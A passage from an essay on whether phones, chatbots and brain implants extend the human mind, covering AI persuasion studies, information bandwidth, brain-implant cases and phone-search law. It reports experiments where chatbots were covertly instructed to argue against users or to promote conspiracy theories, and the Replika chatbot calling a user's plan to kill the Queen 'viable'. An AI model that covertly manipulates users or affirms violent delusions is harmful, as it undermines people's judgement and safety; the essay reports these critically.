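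Older technologies give some reason for optimism. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A meta-analysis covering more than 400,000 older adults linked the use of technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though healthier people may use more technology. Margondai and colleagues treat the question as open for generative AI. The evidence they find that professionals lose skills consists of one contested study of endoscopists, an analogy with pilots and some small or correlational findings. The results for students are firmer because researchers could assign the tool at random, but they concern skills that students were still learning.

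People may also misjudge what the tool does for them. In a randomised trial of early-2025 AI tools, sixteen experienced programmers were 19 per cent slower with the tools but believed they were 20 per cent faster. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' mistake is still a reason to doubt people's own estimates of how much an assistant has added to their minds.

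### Covert persuasion and open argument

An assistant that knows its user and writes its own answers could in principle do what Altman accuses feeds of doing, but more precisely. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot instructed to argue secretly against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used the same chatbot without this instruction. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

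Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues argue that earlier experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on anyone in ordinary life.

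The covert campaign's small effect might partly reflect how seldom the subject came up. Few people discuss a given economic policy with a chatbot every day, so the covert group may have encountered much less argument in eight weeks than the open group did in one sitting. If so, the result is reassuring about chatbots that argue only when the subject comes up, but it is weaker evidence of how well people resist covert arguments when they encounter them. The effect of an open conversation also fades, though *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of it remained a month later. If the same were true here, the effect of one open conversation after a month would still be about four times that of the whole covert campaign.

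AI can be very persuasive even when it is open about trying to persuade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models argued against champion debaters and professional canvassers across nearly 20,000 conversations, and moved people's views about 5 points more than the experts did. The models seem to persuade mostly by supplying a lot of relevant information. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling people beforehand that it would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and their belief still fell by about 9 points. Only forbidding the AI to use evidence or reasoned argument clearly weakened the effect.

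In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. By this distinction, the covert chatbot comes closest to what Altman means by control, and it barely worked. The method that did work depended on the user taking part in an argument, and a person who changes their mind because they were given good reasons hasn't lost control of it.

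The reasons may be false, though. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue for or against it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people trusted AI more after hearing the case for the conspiracy. Later corrections reversed the damage, and telling the model to say only accurate things made it much less able to mislead. So whether users end up with truer beliefs depends heavily on instructions they don't write and usually can't see. This is where chatbots most resemble a recommendation feed, whose weights a company can change overnight.

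People are also less guarded with a machine. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants debated questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said an AI's position was fixed, so participants may have seen no point in trying to change it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that a little teaching can help, which supports Clark's call for new habits.

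Assistants may influence what people do more than what they think. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them talk to an AI about inflation for up to five minutes. It generally advised them to cut back on spending. The conversations changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but did little to change their understanding of the economics. They had asked for advice and acted on it, much as a driver follows directions without learning the route, although they could have ignored it.

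Persuasion on the scale these studies suggest is hard to find outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now, and that there is no evidence of them. A one-point shift could still decide a close election without anyone noticing the cause, but it would be odd to say that the chatbot controlled the voters.

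### Delusions built up with a chatbot

Averages can hide the enormous harm an assistant does to a few people. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail spent weeks telling "Sarai", a companion on the chatbot app Replika, about his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He believed he was a trained assassin of the Sith, the villains in *Star Wars*, and was avenging British atrocities. The chatbot told him he was "well trained" and that the plan was viable. He went to Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow.

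In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Lucy Osler uses the case to argue that a delusion can spread across a person and a chatbot. AI hallucination usually means that an AI gives somebody false information, but Osler focuses on cases where the false belief starts with the user and the two build it up together, as the chatbot affirms it and adds detail. On this account, a chatbot is a tool for thinking that can store a delusion, like a notebook, but it is also a "quasi-Other", which the user experiences rather like another person and which can agree with the delusion.

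Osler uses distributed cognition, a family of theories about thinking that involves both people and their surroundings. Like Heersmink and Sutton, she treats this involvement as a matter of degree. She doesn't claim that a chatbot becomes part of the user's mind in Clark and Chalmers's sense, and the Chail case can be explained without that claim. A human friend who encouraged Chail every night could have sustained the same delusion while remaining a separate person. Chail also had a clinical diagnosis of delusional thinking, so his case can't show that a chatbot would produce such beliefs in someone who was well.

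Sarai lacked a friend's independent judgement. When a married couple remember a holiday together, their agreement is some evidence that they are right, because either could have corrected the other. Sarai's agreement felt to Chail like confirmation from somebody else, but it mostly repeated his own beliefs back to him and encouraged them. Such a chatbot may be most dangerous when users take it for an independent mind but it behaves like an extension of their own.

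Bye and Kuhlmann warn against judging all close users of AI by cases like this. They accept that companies can exploit emotional attachment, but object that institutions now presume anyone in a sustained relationship with a chatbot is confused. Many such users, including many neurodivergent people, know what they are talking to. Their attachment isn't evidence of delusion. Nor does it show that they have merged with the chatbot, since people normally become attached to something other than themselves.

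## How fast information passes between brain and device

People still have to type or speak to an AI assistant and then read or listen to its reply, however capable it becomes. Musk regards this slow connection as the main difference between a person with a phone and a fully merged human. In his 2017 Dubai speech, he said that computers communicate at "a trillion bits per second", while people, who mostly type on a phone, manage about 10 bits per second, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk says humans need to merge with machines*. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he said that an AI would get bored waiting for a person to "spit out a few words", and that communicating with a person would be "like talking to a tree" for the AI.

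He has given different figures for people. On the podcast, he put the average over a day at less than 1 bit per second, reasoning that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates that many tokens (words or parts of words) in a day. In an undated interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Elon Musk on AI infrastructure*, he put the peak at "a few hundred bits per second".

The trillion and the 10 also measure different things. The trillion includes every bit a machine can move, even the many bits a video call uses when nobody speaks or moves, while the 10 includes only the information conveyed by typing.

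### From words per minute to bits per second

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each additional answer doubles the number of possibilities that can be told apart, so ten answers can pick out one of 1,024. The Caltech neuroscientist Markus Meister told The Transmitter that a typist copying a manuscript could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, which makes the typist's rate about 10 bits per second.

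The same rate can be worked out from a typing speed:

Bits per second = words per minute × characters per word × bits per character ÷ 60

Typing researchers define a word as five characters. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses an estimate of about 1 bit per character from Claude Shannon, who founded information theory. This is much lower than the 4.7 bits needed to pick one of 26 letters at random, because English is predictable. After a "q", for example, the letter "u" adds almost no information. Expert typists depend on this predictability too, and slow down sharply when they type random characters.

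For phones, the best measurement comes from *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (2019), in which Palin, Feit and colleagues had 37,370 volunteers copy 15 English sentences. They averaged 36.2 words per minute, which is 3.0 bits per second at five characters per word and one bit per character. For desktop keyboards, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues tested 168,000 volunteers in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*. These volunteers averaged 52 words per minute, according to *What Is the Average Typing Speed?*. For speech, Zheng and Meister use the recommended pace for narrating an instructional presentation.

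| | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Phone typing, average | 36.2 | 3.0 |
| Desktop typing, average | 52 | 4.3 |
| Desktop typing, expert | 120 | 10 |
| Speech | 160 | 13.3 |

Musk's 10 bits per second is therefore right for an expert at a desk but about three times too high for an ordinary phone user. He may have allowed more bits per character, since at 4.7 bits per character the same phone user would produce 14 bits per second. Palin's volunteers probably typed faster than most people normally do, because they had come to a website for testing typing skills, their average age was 24, and they didn't have to think of what to write.

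The estimated rate depends heavily on how much predictability the calculation takes into account. Zheng and Meister also list a rate of 39 bits per second for speech in 17 languages, three times their own figure for English. Coupé and colleagues, who made that estimate, predicted each syllable only from the one before it, whereas Shannon's readers could use everything they had read so far.

Musk's daily average treats each token as a single bit. At five bits a word, a person would have to produce about 17,000 words a day to average 1 bit per second, so he may still be right that many people average less than that. But the low average is poor evidence that the link limits them, because somebody who can speak at 13 bits per second but averages less than 1 leaves the link idle for most of the day.

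### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister argue that slow fingers aren't the problem. They collected measurements of human performance from nearly a century of experiments and competitions, and for each asked how many different outcomes the person could have produced in the time.

In one of their examples, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 4.3 × 10^19 possible arrangements, or roughly 2^65, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second. Solving it took roughly as long, which suggests that the hands were not much slower than the mind.

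Other feats have similar rates. The order of a shuffled pack of cards contains about 226 bits, and a champion memorised one in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits per second. The record for memorising binary digits is 4.9 bits per second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft reach about 10, and top Tetris players about 7.

The senses take in far more information than people act on. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, so an eye's six million cones can transmit about 1.6 billion. They round the input to a billion bits per second, 100 million times the rate at which people act on information. They consider this ratio perhaps the largest unexplained number in brain science.

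Zheng and Meister call the belief that people think much faster than they can express themselves "the Musk illusion". A person could have any one of about 1,000 thoughts in the next second, and so feels able to have them all at once, but has them one at a time. They predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, whom they thank in the paper, told Scientific American that conscious thought seems to have a built-in speed limit, which "no amount of neural engineering" may be able to bypass.

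The limit of 10 bits per second is less exact than the paper's title suggests. Its table gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the 10-bit figure contested and says the part of thinking that handles one thing at a time runs at "tens of bits per second". Musk's remark that he often plays podcasts at 1.5 or 2 times normal speed fits this higher range, since speech at double speed carries about 27 bits per second.

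These differences support Musk's argument a little. If people read at 28 bits per second or more and type on a phone at 3, then output is the slower direction, as he says. A better link might make a phone user's output several times faster, but dictation already does that without surgery. Musk told Fridman that Neuralink might reach 100 or 1,000 bits per second, and perhaps a million within five years. None of the measurements comes near those rates.

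Musk also gave a reason to doubt that the extra bits would be worth much. He described speech as lossy compression, in which the speaker reduces a concept to a few syllables and hopes the listener can reconstruct it. He conceded that this may be healthy, because it forces people to work out what matters most, and expected them to become "far more verbose" if the data rate rose. He compared this to iPhone apps that take up several megabytes just to display "Hello world". If people use the extra bits to say the same things at greater length, a higher data rate won't bring them closer to the machine.

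### The signals that the count leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them, he said, would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski have since argued in a formal reply that the brain handles more than 10 bits per second.

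Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second. Its calculation uses 14 groups of joints, allows each only ten positions and records them ten times a second. Each reading counts as log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and 14 × 3.32 × 10 is about 465. But this assumes that all ten positions are equally likely at every reading, the same mistake as counting 4.7 bits for each letter of English. An elbow that was straight a tenth of a second ago is probably still nearly straight, so the true figure must be lower.

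The likeliest answer to Sauerbrei is that the two sides are counting different things. Zheng and Meister count only differences that change the result of a task. Pressing a key harder doesn't change the text, so it adds nothing to the typist's rate. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) develops this idea with the Rubik's cube. A skilled solver makes only a few choices a second, such as which face to turn, while the spinal cord, muscles and sense of touch do the fast, detailed work of turning it. So the nervous system can handle far more than 10 bits per second while the person makes choices at about that rate. Sauerbrei seems to accept the low rate for choices, since he called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

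His objection matters most for implants that move a robotic arm or an exoskeleton, which might use those fast bodily signals to adjust a grip. It gives much less support to Musk's hope of symbiosis with AI, which depends on people telling a machine what they want.

Zheng and Meister haven't completely ruled out a faster stream of thought. Jiang points out that the measurements all come from people acting through their bodies, so an inner stream of plans might run faster. But nobody has measured such a stream, and Jiang doubts it could run orders of magnitude faster, because brains evolved to control bodies that move at a certain speed.

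### What implants have achieved

Researchers usually test how well an implant controls a cursor with a grid of squares, in which the person has to move to a particular square and select it. For a grid of *N* squares, the rate is:

Bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

With 1,025 squares, each correct selection is worth 10 bits, so a person who makes one every second without mistakes scores 10 bits per second.

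In 2017, Stanford researchers reported rates of 3.7, 2.2 and 1.4 bits per second for three volunteers with brain implants, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed and was the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, reached 8.0 bits per second in the company's first trial. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) compares this with about 10 for an ordinary mouse. In January 2026, Neuralink reported that several participants had exceeded the 8 to 10 typical of able-bodied mouse users, and that one, Nick, had passed 10 within his first week (Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026)).

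Speech interfaces decode a person's brain activity as they try to talk. In 2023, two teams each tested one on a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports speeds of 78 words per minute with a 1,024-word vocabulary and 62 words per minute with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest test so far. A 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, had 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, software estimated which speech sounds he was trying to make, and a language model turned these into the most likely words. He kept a full-time job and used the system at home for more than 3,800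 hours over nearly two years, averaging 56 words per minute.

| Who was tested | Task | Result | Able-bodied baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two women, 2023 | Speech | 78 and 62 words per minute (6.5 and 5.2 bits per second) | Conversation, 160 words per minute (13.3) |
| Arbaugh, 2024 | Cursor | 8.0 bits per second | Mouse, about 10 |
| Nick, 2026 | Cursor | Over 10 bits per second | Mouse, 8 to 10 |
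| Man with ALS, 2026 | Speech | 56 words per minute (4.7 bits per second) | Conversation, 160 words per minute (13.3) |
| Man with ALS, 2026 | Cursor | 2.9 bits per second | Mouse, 8 to 10 |

The conversions for speech overstate the systems' performance because they count every decoded word as correct. The man with ALS rated 53 per cent of his sentences as completely right at the first attempt and corrected another 13 per cent himself.

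The cursor and speech figures don't measure the same thing, because the squares in a grid come up at random, unlike the words in a sentence. The cursor formula counts each selection on a 27-key screen keyboard as 4.7 bits. At 10 bits per second, someone could pick about two characters a second, which is around 25 words per minute but only 2 bits per second of English. So Nick's cursor is as fast as a good mouse, but the man with ALS can write much faster by trying to speak.

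His 4.7 bits per second is directly comparable with the typing speeds and close to the 4.3 of an average desktop keyboard, so bandwidth does not currently separate an implant from a keyboard. Someone who holds the degree claim might welcome this, because it means the first implants are not much faster than ordinary devices. But if bandwidth were the chief difference, a man with electrodes in his brain would be no more merged with his computer than an office worker is. Musk would have to accept that or name some other difference.

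Adding electrodes should help, but each extra one helps less. Hahn et al. (2025) studied 14 implanted arrays and measured how clearly the intended movement stood out from the noise. The score rose with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so going from 100 to 200 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000 would. The best three arrays scored above 4.5, compared with 6.29 for an able-bodied person using a mouse. The man with ALS went from about 30 words per minute to more than 50 without any new electrodes. He had stopped trying to make sounds and only mouthed the words, which he found less tiring, but the software was also improving.

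In a preclinical benchmark, Paradromics measured more than 200 bits per second through its implant. That is how much information the device can carry, and it doesn't mean that anyone has that much to send. Jiang distinguishes between the signal that electrodes record, the brain states that software can tell apart in it, and what the person selects, confirms and expresses. Companies can greatly increase the amount of signal recorded without helping the person communicate much more.

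An implant could still get around the 10-bit limit by reading things its owner isn't trying to communicate. Several candidate words may be active in the brain at once, and people prepare movements that they then cancel. With enough of these signals, the implant might work out what its owner wants without being told, which Musk says phones do badly. But an implant that acted on wishes its owner hadn't confirmed would work much like a recommendation feed, which also predicts what people want from signals they never meant to send. It would also fit poorly with Musk's view of people as the "source of will".

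### Lucy's slow memory

Clark and Chalmers considered in 1998 whether a slow link keeps something out of the mind. Inga's memory presumably has a fast connection to the rest of her mind, while Otto has to reach his notebook with his hands and eyes. To test whether this matters, Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is in her brain but, through unusual biology or a past accident, has only a poor connection to the rest of her mind. Recalling that the museum is on 53rd Street is less efficient for Lucy than for Inga, but she can still do it when she needs to, so it would be very odd to say that she doesn't believe the museum is there.

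If Lucy still has her belief despite a slow link, then a slow link is no reason to deny that Otto has his, and 3 bits per second is no reason to exclude a phone from its owner's mind. This supports the extension claim by removing an objection to it, but it doesn't show that the phone is part of the mind. A critic can say that Lucy's memory still counts because it was already part of her mind.

Lucy shows that a fast link isn't necessary, and Zheng and Meister's figures suggest that it isn't enough either. Someone looking at a tree can take in more than a billion bits per second through the cones of one eye, over a thousand times the rate that Musk hopes an implant will reach, yet the tree doesn't become part of their mind. So more bandwidth alone won't make a phone part of the mind, and a phone that is already part of it didn't need an implant to become so.

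A defender of Musk could reply that speed changes how people treat a device, and there is some evidence for this. In Ward's experiments on search, people stopped mistaking Google's answers for their own memories when the results arrived slowly. But that is an effect of delay (how long a response takes to arrive), not bandwidth (how much information the link carries per second). A link can have a short delay without high bandwidth, or the reverse. Paradromics reports that its implant can carry more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, or more than 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds.

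Delay matters more than transfer rate for the trust and glue conditions, because they require information to be available when the person needs it. The information is often very short. "53rd Street" is 11 characters, or about 11 bits, and anyone can read it in less than a second. Most of the time goes on getting the phone out and finding the right note. The man with ALS controls his cursor at about a third of the speed of a mouse, but if he relies on the notes on his computer and trusts them, the case for counting them as part of his mind is as good as it is for anyone else's notes.

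## When the device is taken away: a brain implant, a phone and the law

If a brain implant is just a faster phone, losing it should be much like losing a phone. Few people have had an implant that worked well and then lost it. The best-documented case is Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) reports on interviews with her over six years.

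### Rita Leggett's implant

From the age of 18, Leggett had a seizure about once a week. She once fell down some stairs during a seizure and broke her jaw so badly that surgeons rebuilt it with a piece of rib. According to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*, she couldn't go to the supermarket alone. In November 2010, when she was 49, she joined the first human trial of a device from NeuroVista, a company in Seattle. The New Yorker's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes how it worked:

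1. A surgeon laid a strip with 16 electrodes across the surface of her brain and ran wires under her skin to a transmitter in her chest.
2. The transmitter sent her brain signals to a unit the size of two flip phones, which she wore on her belt.
3. Once the device had recorded about half a dozen of her seizures, researchers tuned an algorithm to recognise the signs of another.
4. When the algorithm predicted a seizure, a red light came on, about 15 minutes ahead.
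5. She took medication, which had time to work, and the seizure didn't happen.

The device read her brain directly but put nothing into it. She learned of a coming seizure by looking at a light, much as a phone's owner sees a notification. The light was either on or off, so it conveyed at most one bit, far less information than most people get from a text message. Yet she told The New Yorker that she and the device "became one", and she had never before had a self she could trust.

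In 2013, NeuroVista ran out of money and would no longer be able to help if a battery died, a wire broke or the wound became infected. Leggett and her husband tried to buy the device but were refused, partly for this reason, according to *The Trauma of Losing Your Own Identity Again* (Tubig and Gilbert, 2023). Press reports say she was forced to have it removed. Tubig and Gilbert note that surgeons need a patient's consent to take out an implant, so she presumably agreed to an operation she didn't want because the alternative was an implant that nobody would maintain.

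Her seizures came back. "I have never again felt as safe and secure," she said later in an MIT Technology Review report excerpted by jmason.ie (2024). She said "they" had taken away a part of her that she could rely on. When The New Yorker's reporter visited in 2020, more than six years after the operation, Leggett wept as soon as the conversation turned to the device.

### What her case can show

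Leggett lost a device that she felt was part of her, and she also lost control of her epilepsy. Either loss could explain her grief. Tubig and Gilbert interviewed a man with quadriplegia whose implant let him move his right arm. He had always known that his implant was temporary, but said that losing one he expected to keep would be "almost the same amount of trauma" as his spinal injury. Tubig and Gilbert suggest that such a loss could harm someone's identity by taking away either abilities or a device that they experience as part of themselves. Separating these explanations would require a patient who lost the device but kept its benefits, perhaps because a new drug worked equally well.

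Leggett's descriptions don't settle the matter. She said that the device "became me", but The New Yorker's reporter thought she spoke of it as if it were a partner, which would make it separate from her. Gilbert first contacted her in 2015, two years after the operation, so she was describing life with the implant from memory, and losing it may have affected her account. She was also one of the lucky patients. Of the 15 people chosen for the trial, 10 completed it, and the device was remarkably effective for three.

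Hannah Galvin, another patient in the trial, hated her implant. She had always tried to ignore her epilepsy, and now a light flashed all the time because the device was correctly detecting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day. She felt there was someone in her head who wasn't her. She became depressed, and was enormously relieved when the device came out. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the trial's patients and found that the implant strengthened some patients' sense of self and control, while others felt distress and a loss of control.

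Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, compares Leggett with a patient whose story closely resembles Galvin's. Both patients had a device close to the brain that interacted with it continuously and played a large part in their mental lives. He concludes that these features may be enough to extend a person's thinking but not the self, which also requires the person to experience the device as their own. Leggett accepted her illness and trusted the warnings, while the other patient rejected both.

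This comparison is awkward for the degree claim because the speed of the link doesn't explain the two women's different reactions. Both had the same kind of implant, with the same bandwidth, but one felt completed by it and the other felt invaded.

### Losing a phone

People can also feel violated when they lose control of an ordinary device. Philosophical Disquisitions (2017) describes a computer virus victim who felt personally assaulted, although in law the attack was only an offence against property. But someone who loses a phone can usually buy another and restore their contacts and notes from a backup. The experiments on phone separation found anxiety while a phone rang unanswered, which is much milder than still grieving six years later.

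Not everyone would recover so easily. Cassinadri imagines "Cloud-Otto", who, like Smart's version of Otto, uses a smartphone and online storage instead of a notebook. If somebody erased his stored data, he might lose more than Galvin did when surgeons removed her implant. The harm depends on what the device did for its owner and whether anything can replace it, so losing an implant isn't always worse than losing a phone or online data.

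### What bandwidth leaves out

Five other differences between a phone and an implant affect what it is like to live with one and to lose it.

| | Phone | NeuroVista implant | Is it a matter of degree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | None | Needed to fit it and to remove it | The risk is, but opening the body is not |
| Putting it down | At any time | Only the unit on the belt | Yes |
| Noticing its signals | Usually, through the senses | As a light on the unit | Awareness is, but bypassing the senses is not |
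| Who can update it or switch it off | Owner, manufacturer and app companies | Mainly the company and its researchers | Yes |
| Replacing it | Usually easy | Impossible once the company closed | Yes |

Surgery makes a device hard to try out and hard to give up. Phoenix predicts that people will accept implants as they accepted smartphones, but anyone who regretted buying a smartphone could put it away. Surgery matters less to whether a device is part of the mind, since a steel pin in someone's hip is inside the body but plays no part in their thinking.

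People can put some devices down more easily than others. Leggett could have stopped the warnings by leaving her belt unit at home, though the electrodes would still have been on her brain. A phone's owner can physically put it down but may need it for work, and most people who signed up to block mobile internet for two weeks didn't keep to it.

The most important difference between an implant and a phone is probably how their signals reach the brain. Cassinadri describes Bublitz's distinction between indirect influences, which reach people through their senses, and direct ones, which act on the brain by another route. People can often notice, question and resist an indirect influence. They may have no chance to do so with a deep-brain stimulator, an implant that sends electrical pulses into the brain to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease.

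The New Yorker describes a French study from 2006 of patients whose brain implants had otherwise worked well. Within two years, the marriages or relationships of 65 per cent had broken down, and 64 per cent wanted to leave their careers. One patient said he felt like RoboCop, under remote control. Gilbert suspects some of the marriages had been built around the illness and couldn't survive its treatment, so the figures don't show that the electrical pulses themselves changed people's feelings. But the patients could not have inspected those pulses the way they might inspect a post on a feed.

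Zohny and colleagues, whom Cassinadri also discusses, object that the route information takes into the brain matters only because it usually affects how much control people have. They imagine an interface that sends information straight into someone's brain but lets them perceive it as if it had come through the senses. The person could still stop and question it. And a phone can influence people without their noticing, as when a feed's ranking affects their mood. So a person's control over what reaches their brain comes in degrees, even though the route either passes through the senses or doesn't.

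Companies have a lot of power over both phones and brain implants. A phone manufacturer can change how a phone works overnight, and NeuroVista's failure ended support for every implant it had fitted. But a person can refuse a phone update and keep using the phone for a while, whereas a hacker who took over a brain stimulator, which Cassinadri calls "brainjacking", could cause its owner pain. Phones may still be the greater threat to privacy. Cassinadri cites a patient with a stimulator who was more worried about what their smartphone revealed.

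How easily someone can replace a device depends largely on the market. Tubig and Gilbert point out that any hospital with a cardiology service can look after a pacemaker, while only a few specialist centres can support a brain implant. If brain implants became as common as pacemakers, a company's failure would matter much less. Leggett's next device might still have needed time to learn her seizures, just as a new phone keyboard needs time to learn its owner's vocabulary.

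### Small steps and differences in kind

Most of these differences come in degrees, so a defender of the degree claim could, as Phoenix does, arrange devices in a series that ends with implants. If no single step turns a tool into part of a person, it may seem that the last device can't differ in kind from the first.

That doesn't follow. A man can go bald one hair at a time, but being bald is still different from having a full head of hair, even if nobody can say which lost hair made him bald. Cassinadri thinks of mental extension similarly. A device can be more or less reliable, trusted, fast, personalised or hard to replace, and he holds that a highly integrated device is part of the mind even though the threshold is blurred.

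The series may also contain a sudden change, even if each step looks small on a diagram, just as water warms gradually and then boils. A phone, a watch and an earpiece all reach their owner through the senses, but a brain stimulator bypasses them.

That change doesn't happen when the device enters the skull, though most people would put it there. Leggett's implant was inside her skull but still communicated with her through a light. The implants that let paralysed people move a cursor or write also show the results on a screen. For devices like these, the claim that an implant differs from a phone only in degree is defensible, though bandwidth isn't the main difference. The claim is much less plausible for implants that act on the brain directly, which would come closest to a merger.

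Ethicists disagree about how much brain-computer interfaces differ from earlier technology. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a 2017 review, found that some writers see the interfaces as one more way of altering ourselves with technology, like sports equipment or artificial body parts, while others think direct contact between brain and machine threatens what makes people human.

### A feature of human anatomy

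Courts ruling on police searches of phones have come close to the extension claim without adopting it. When American police arrest someone, they can normally search the property on that person without a warrant. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered whether this applies to phones. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that phones had become so pervasive that a visitor from Mars might take them for "an important feature of human anatomy".

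The court ruled unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, as SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* reported. The remark about anatomy was a joke about how common phones are, and the ruling didn't depend on it. Roberts was concerned with how much private information a phone holds. According to EPIC's *Riley v. California*, he said that equating a search of phone data with a search of physical objects was like equating a ride on horseback with a flight to the moon.

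So the court gave phones strong protection as private records. With a warrant, police can read those records, just as they can read a diary. But they normally can't use a warrant to make a suspect recite memories, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from being forced to be witnesses against themselves. If the law treated a phone's notes as its owner's memories, a warrant would seem to be the wrong kind of permission for reading them.

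### Whose thumb, and who moved it

The Fifth Amendment affects how police can unlock a phone. It protects a person only from compelled communication that is both incriminating and "testimonial", meaning it discloses something the person knows or asserts. Police can therefore make a suspect give fingerprints or a blood sample.

In *United States v. Payne* (2024), officers grabbed a man's thumb and used it to unlock his phone. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering the western states, held that the unlocking was not testimonial. The D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, reached a different result in *United States v. Jeffrey Brown* (2025). One of the defendants, Peter Schwartz, had been convicted of assaulting police at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. FBI agents found a phone in his bedroom and asked for the password. He offered three, none of which worked, and an agent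 then got him to open the phone with his thumb. The government later conceded that it had compelled him.

The court compared this to making him take a lie-detector test. By opening the phone, Schwartz had in effect told the FBI that he knew how to open it and that he controlled it. The agents photographed his messages and used them to get a second warrant, and prosecutors showed some of the messages to the jury. The court ruled that the trial judge should have excluded the evidence and sent the case back to decide which convictions could stand. President Trump's general pardon then ended the proceedings, according to Police1.

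The Federalist Society's *Do Compelled Biometrics Violate the Fifth Amendment?* presents the two rulings as a split between courts. The D.C. Circuit said they were consistent, because the officers in *Payne* chose the finger and moved it themselves, while Schwartz had to use his own knowledge. The Ninth Circuit had also said it might have ruled differently if Payne had been made to choose the finger. The distinction makes sense but protects very little, because choosing one finger out of ten conveys at most 3.3 bits, and officers can instead try each finger in turn.

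It is also the opposite of what the extension claim would suggest. The court protected what Schwartz knew about his phone, and excluded his messages only because the FBI had used that knowledge to reach them. Nothing in this reasoning would stop agents with a warrant from reading the same messages after unlocking the phone without his help. If the messages were part of his mind, it would be strange for his rights to depend on whether he or an agent had moved his thumb. The rulings don't refute the extension claim, because the judges were deciding what police may do, not where minds end. But they do show that American law can give phones strong protection while still placing a person's knowledge in the head.

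### Laws on neural data

In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their consumer privacy laws. California defines neural data as information produced by measuring the activity of a person's central or peripheral nervous system, and excludes anything inferred from non-neural information. If a company used a brain sensor to detect that someone was anxious, the reading would be neural data, but the same conclusion drawn from how they typed on their phone would not be.

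These laws give special treatment to data from the nervous system, whether or not the device that records it is implanted. A headband that records brain activity through the scalp falls within California's definition, although its owner can take it off at any time. California also protects some phone data, since its list of sensitive information includes precise location and the contents of text messages. Legislators could limit what companies do with all this data without deciding whether any of it was part of a person's mind.

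### Is breaking a phone an assault?

Some philosophers think the law should go further. Chalmers has written that if a phone is part of its owner, stealing it is "more akin to assault" than to theft, in a passage quoted by Autonomy's *The ethics of extension*. Carter and Palermos (2016), in *Is Having Your Computer Compromised a Personal Assault?*, set out the argument in three steps:

1. Intentionally harming a part of a person that is responsible for their mental or other faculties is a personal assault.
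2. Devices can be among the parts responsible for a person's mental faculties if they are properly integrated with the person's thinking.
3. So intentionally damaging such a device is plausibly a personal assault.

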